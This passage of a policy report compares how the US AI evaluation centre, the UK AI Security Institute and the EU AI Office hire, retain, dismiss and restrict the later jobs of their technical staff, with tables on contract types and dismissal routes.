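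Britain's rules on the jobs civil servants take after leaving are stricter in one way than the American ones. For one or two years, depending on seniority, former civil servants may need permission to join an organisation they dealt with officially, or one whose competitors' confidential information they saw. An evaluator who had tested several companies' unreleased models would probably meet both conditions. The department could impose a waiting period or restrict the evaluator's work in the new job, while an American evaluator could join one of those companies the next day. But the British rules are hard to enforce against someone who has already left.

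The best-known recent British dispute concerned a different body, ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. Matt Clifford resigned as its chair in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary committee said afterwards that questions remained about the conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The case suggests that political embarrassment can force someone to choose between two roles, at least if they are prominent. Embarrassment would not help much with a junior evaluator whose interests only a manager knows about.

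### Four kinds of staff in Brussels

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which fills posts in four main ways. The table shows the general limits, which can differ for particular posts.

| Type of staff | Employer | Usual maximum stay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Commission | No end date |
| Temporary agent | Commission | Four years, plus one extension of up to two |
| Contract agent at the AI Office | Commission | One year at first, six in total |
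| Seconded national expert | A member state's government or public body | Four years, exceptionally six |

Permanent officials normally enter through EU-wide competitions. The European Commission (2026) uses temporary agents for vacant posts or highly specialised tasks, and contract agents for extra capacity where it has too few officials. A seconded national expert is still paid by the home government and normally returns to it. This resembles an IPA assignment, but an expert on loan from a government that wants its national AI company to succeed might find it awkward to investigate that company.

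In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts to enforce the AI Act. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test, which the Commission can ask them to sit after they apply.

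If the Commission extended such a contract one year at a time, an evaluator would face five renewal decisions in six years. Career officials normally make these decisions, so a politician has less direct leverage over the evaluator than an American renewal might give. But this does not protect the evaluator from a manager who wants to keep a company cooperative.

The notice states only that conflict-of-interest rules apply. The EU's general staff rules bar employees from handling a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Employees must also report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the institution can forbid or restrict work that is related to their last three years of service and conflicts with its interests. These limits on later jobs could matter especially for contract agents, because all of them will eventually need another job.

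### Why the AI Office struggles to recruit

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The office seems to have grown by about half as much as planned, though these figures are rounded minimums. They do not show how many people hold each type of contract.

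By summer 2026, the two units that do most of the work on advanced models and compliance employed 71 people (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Filling all 40 new posts would bring them to 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

Pay is one reason. In 2025 the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, and the Commission's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excluded many specialists, and informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities narrowed the choice further. The office still had no lead scientific adviser nine months after applications closed. By summer 2026 Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been given what appears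 to be the same post.

At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the institute to the safety unit. Three moves are too few to measure anything, but they show that the two bodies compete for the same people. The office has lost staff to the institute despite offering the possibility of a six-year stay.

### Dismissal and political turnover

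The table compares the position of an ordinary technical employee in each body.

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on dismissal | Agency managers | Departmental officials | Commission managers |
| Main challenge to a dismissal | Merit Systems Protection Board, usually after one year | Employment tribunal, usually after two years | Internal complaint, then the EU's General Court |
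| When a fixed term expires | No appeal to the Board | Counts as a dismissal, so a tribunal claim is possible | Staff can challenge a refusal to renew |
| Posts that change with a government | In practice, the director | The prime minister's AI adviser, but not the institute's staff | None in the office, though its commissioner may change |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory where necessary since August 2026 |

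British staff have had a calmer time than American staff, probably mainly because British ministers, by law and custom, leave the management of individual civil servants to other officials. Formal job protection cannot explain the difference, because a British evaluator waits longer for it than an American one, and a British tribunal is more likely to award money than to restore the job.

No government has seriously tested that custom at the institute. Both Labour prime ministers wanted its work, and neither is known to have tried to remove its staff. American civil service rules also looked solid under presidents who left most career employees alone. A British government that regarded the institute as an obstacle could close it or cut its budget without dismissing anyone for cause.

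### Other differences between the three bodies

The largest difference is money. According to ABC News, the US centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer reports £100 million in initial funding for the institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office, but these sums may cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to annual spending. The gap between the US and British annual budgets alone could explain much of Britain's greater stability.

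The legal mandates differ too. The AI Office enforces a law and needs investigators and lawyers as well as evaluators, so its headcount is not comparable with a research institute's. Its power to demand access should make its staff less afraid of upsetting a company, whatever contract they hold. The British institute has no such power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

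Location also affects recruitment, since London already has many AI researchers and Brussels has few. The political systems are even harder to compare. A new US president can replace thousands of appointees, while a new British prime minister brings in ministers and a small group of advisers. No single election hands the EU's whole executive to an opposition party.

A comparison within the British institute would avoid most of these problems. Specialists who entered through class approvals work beside colleagues who won permanent posts in open competition. Both groups have the same budget, leaders and access to models. If the institute published departure figures by type of contract, researchers could see whether the permanent staff stay longer, and whether either group left in larger numbers after July 2024 or July 2026.
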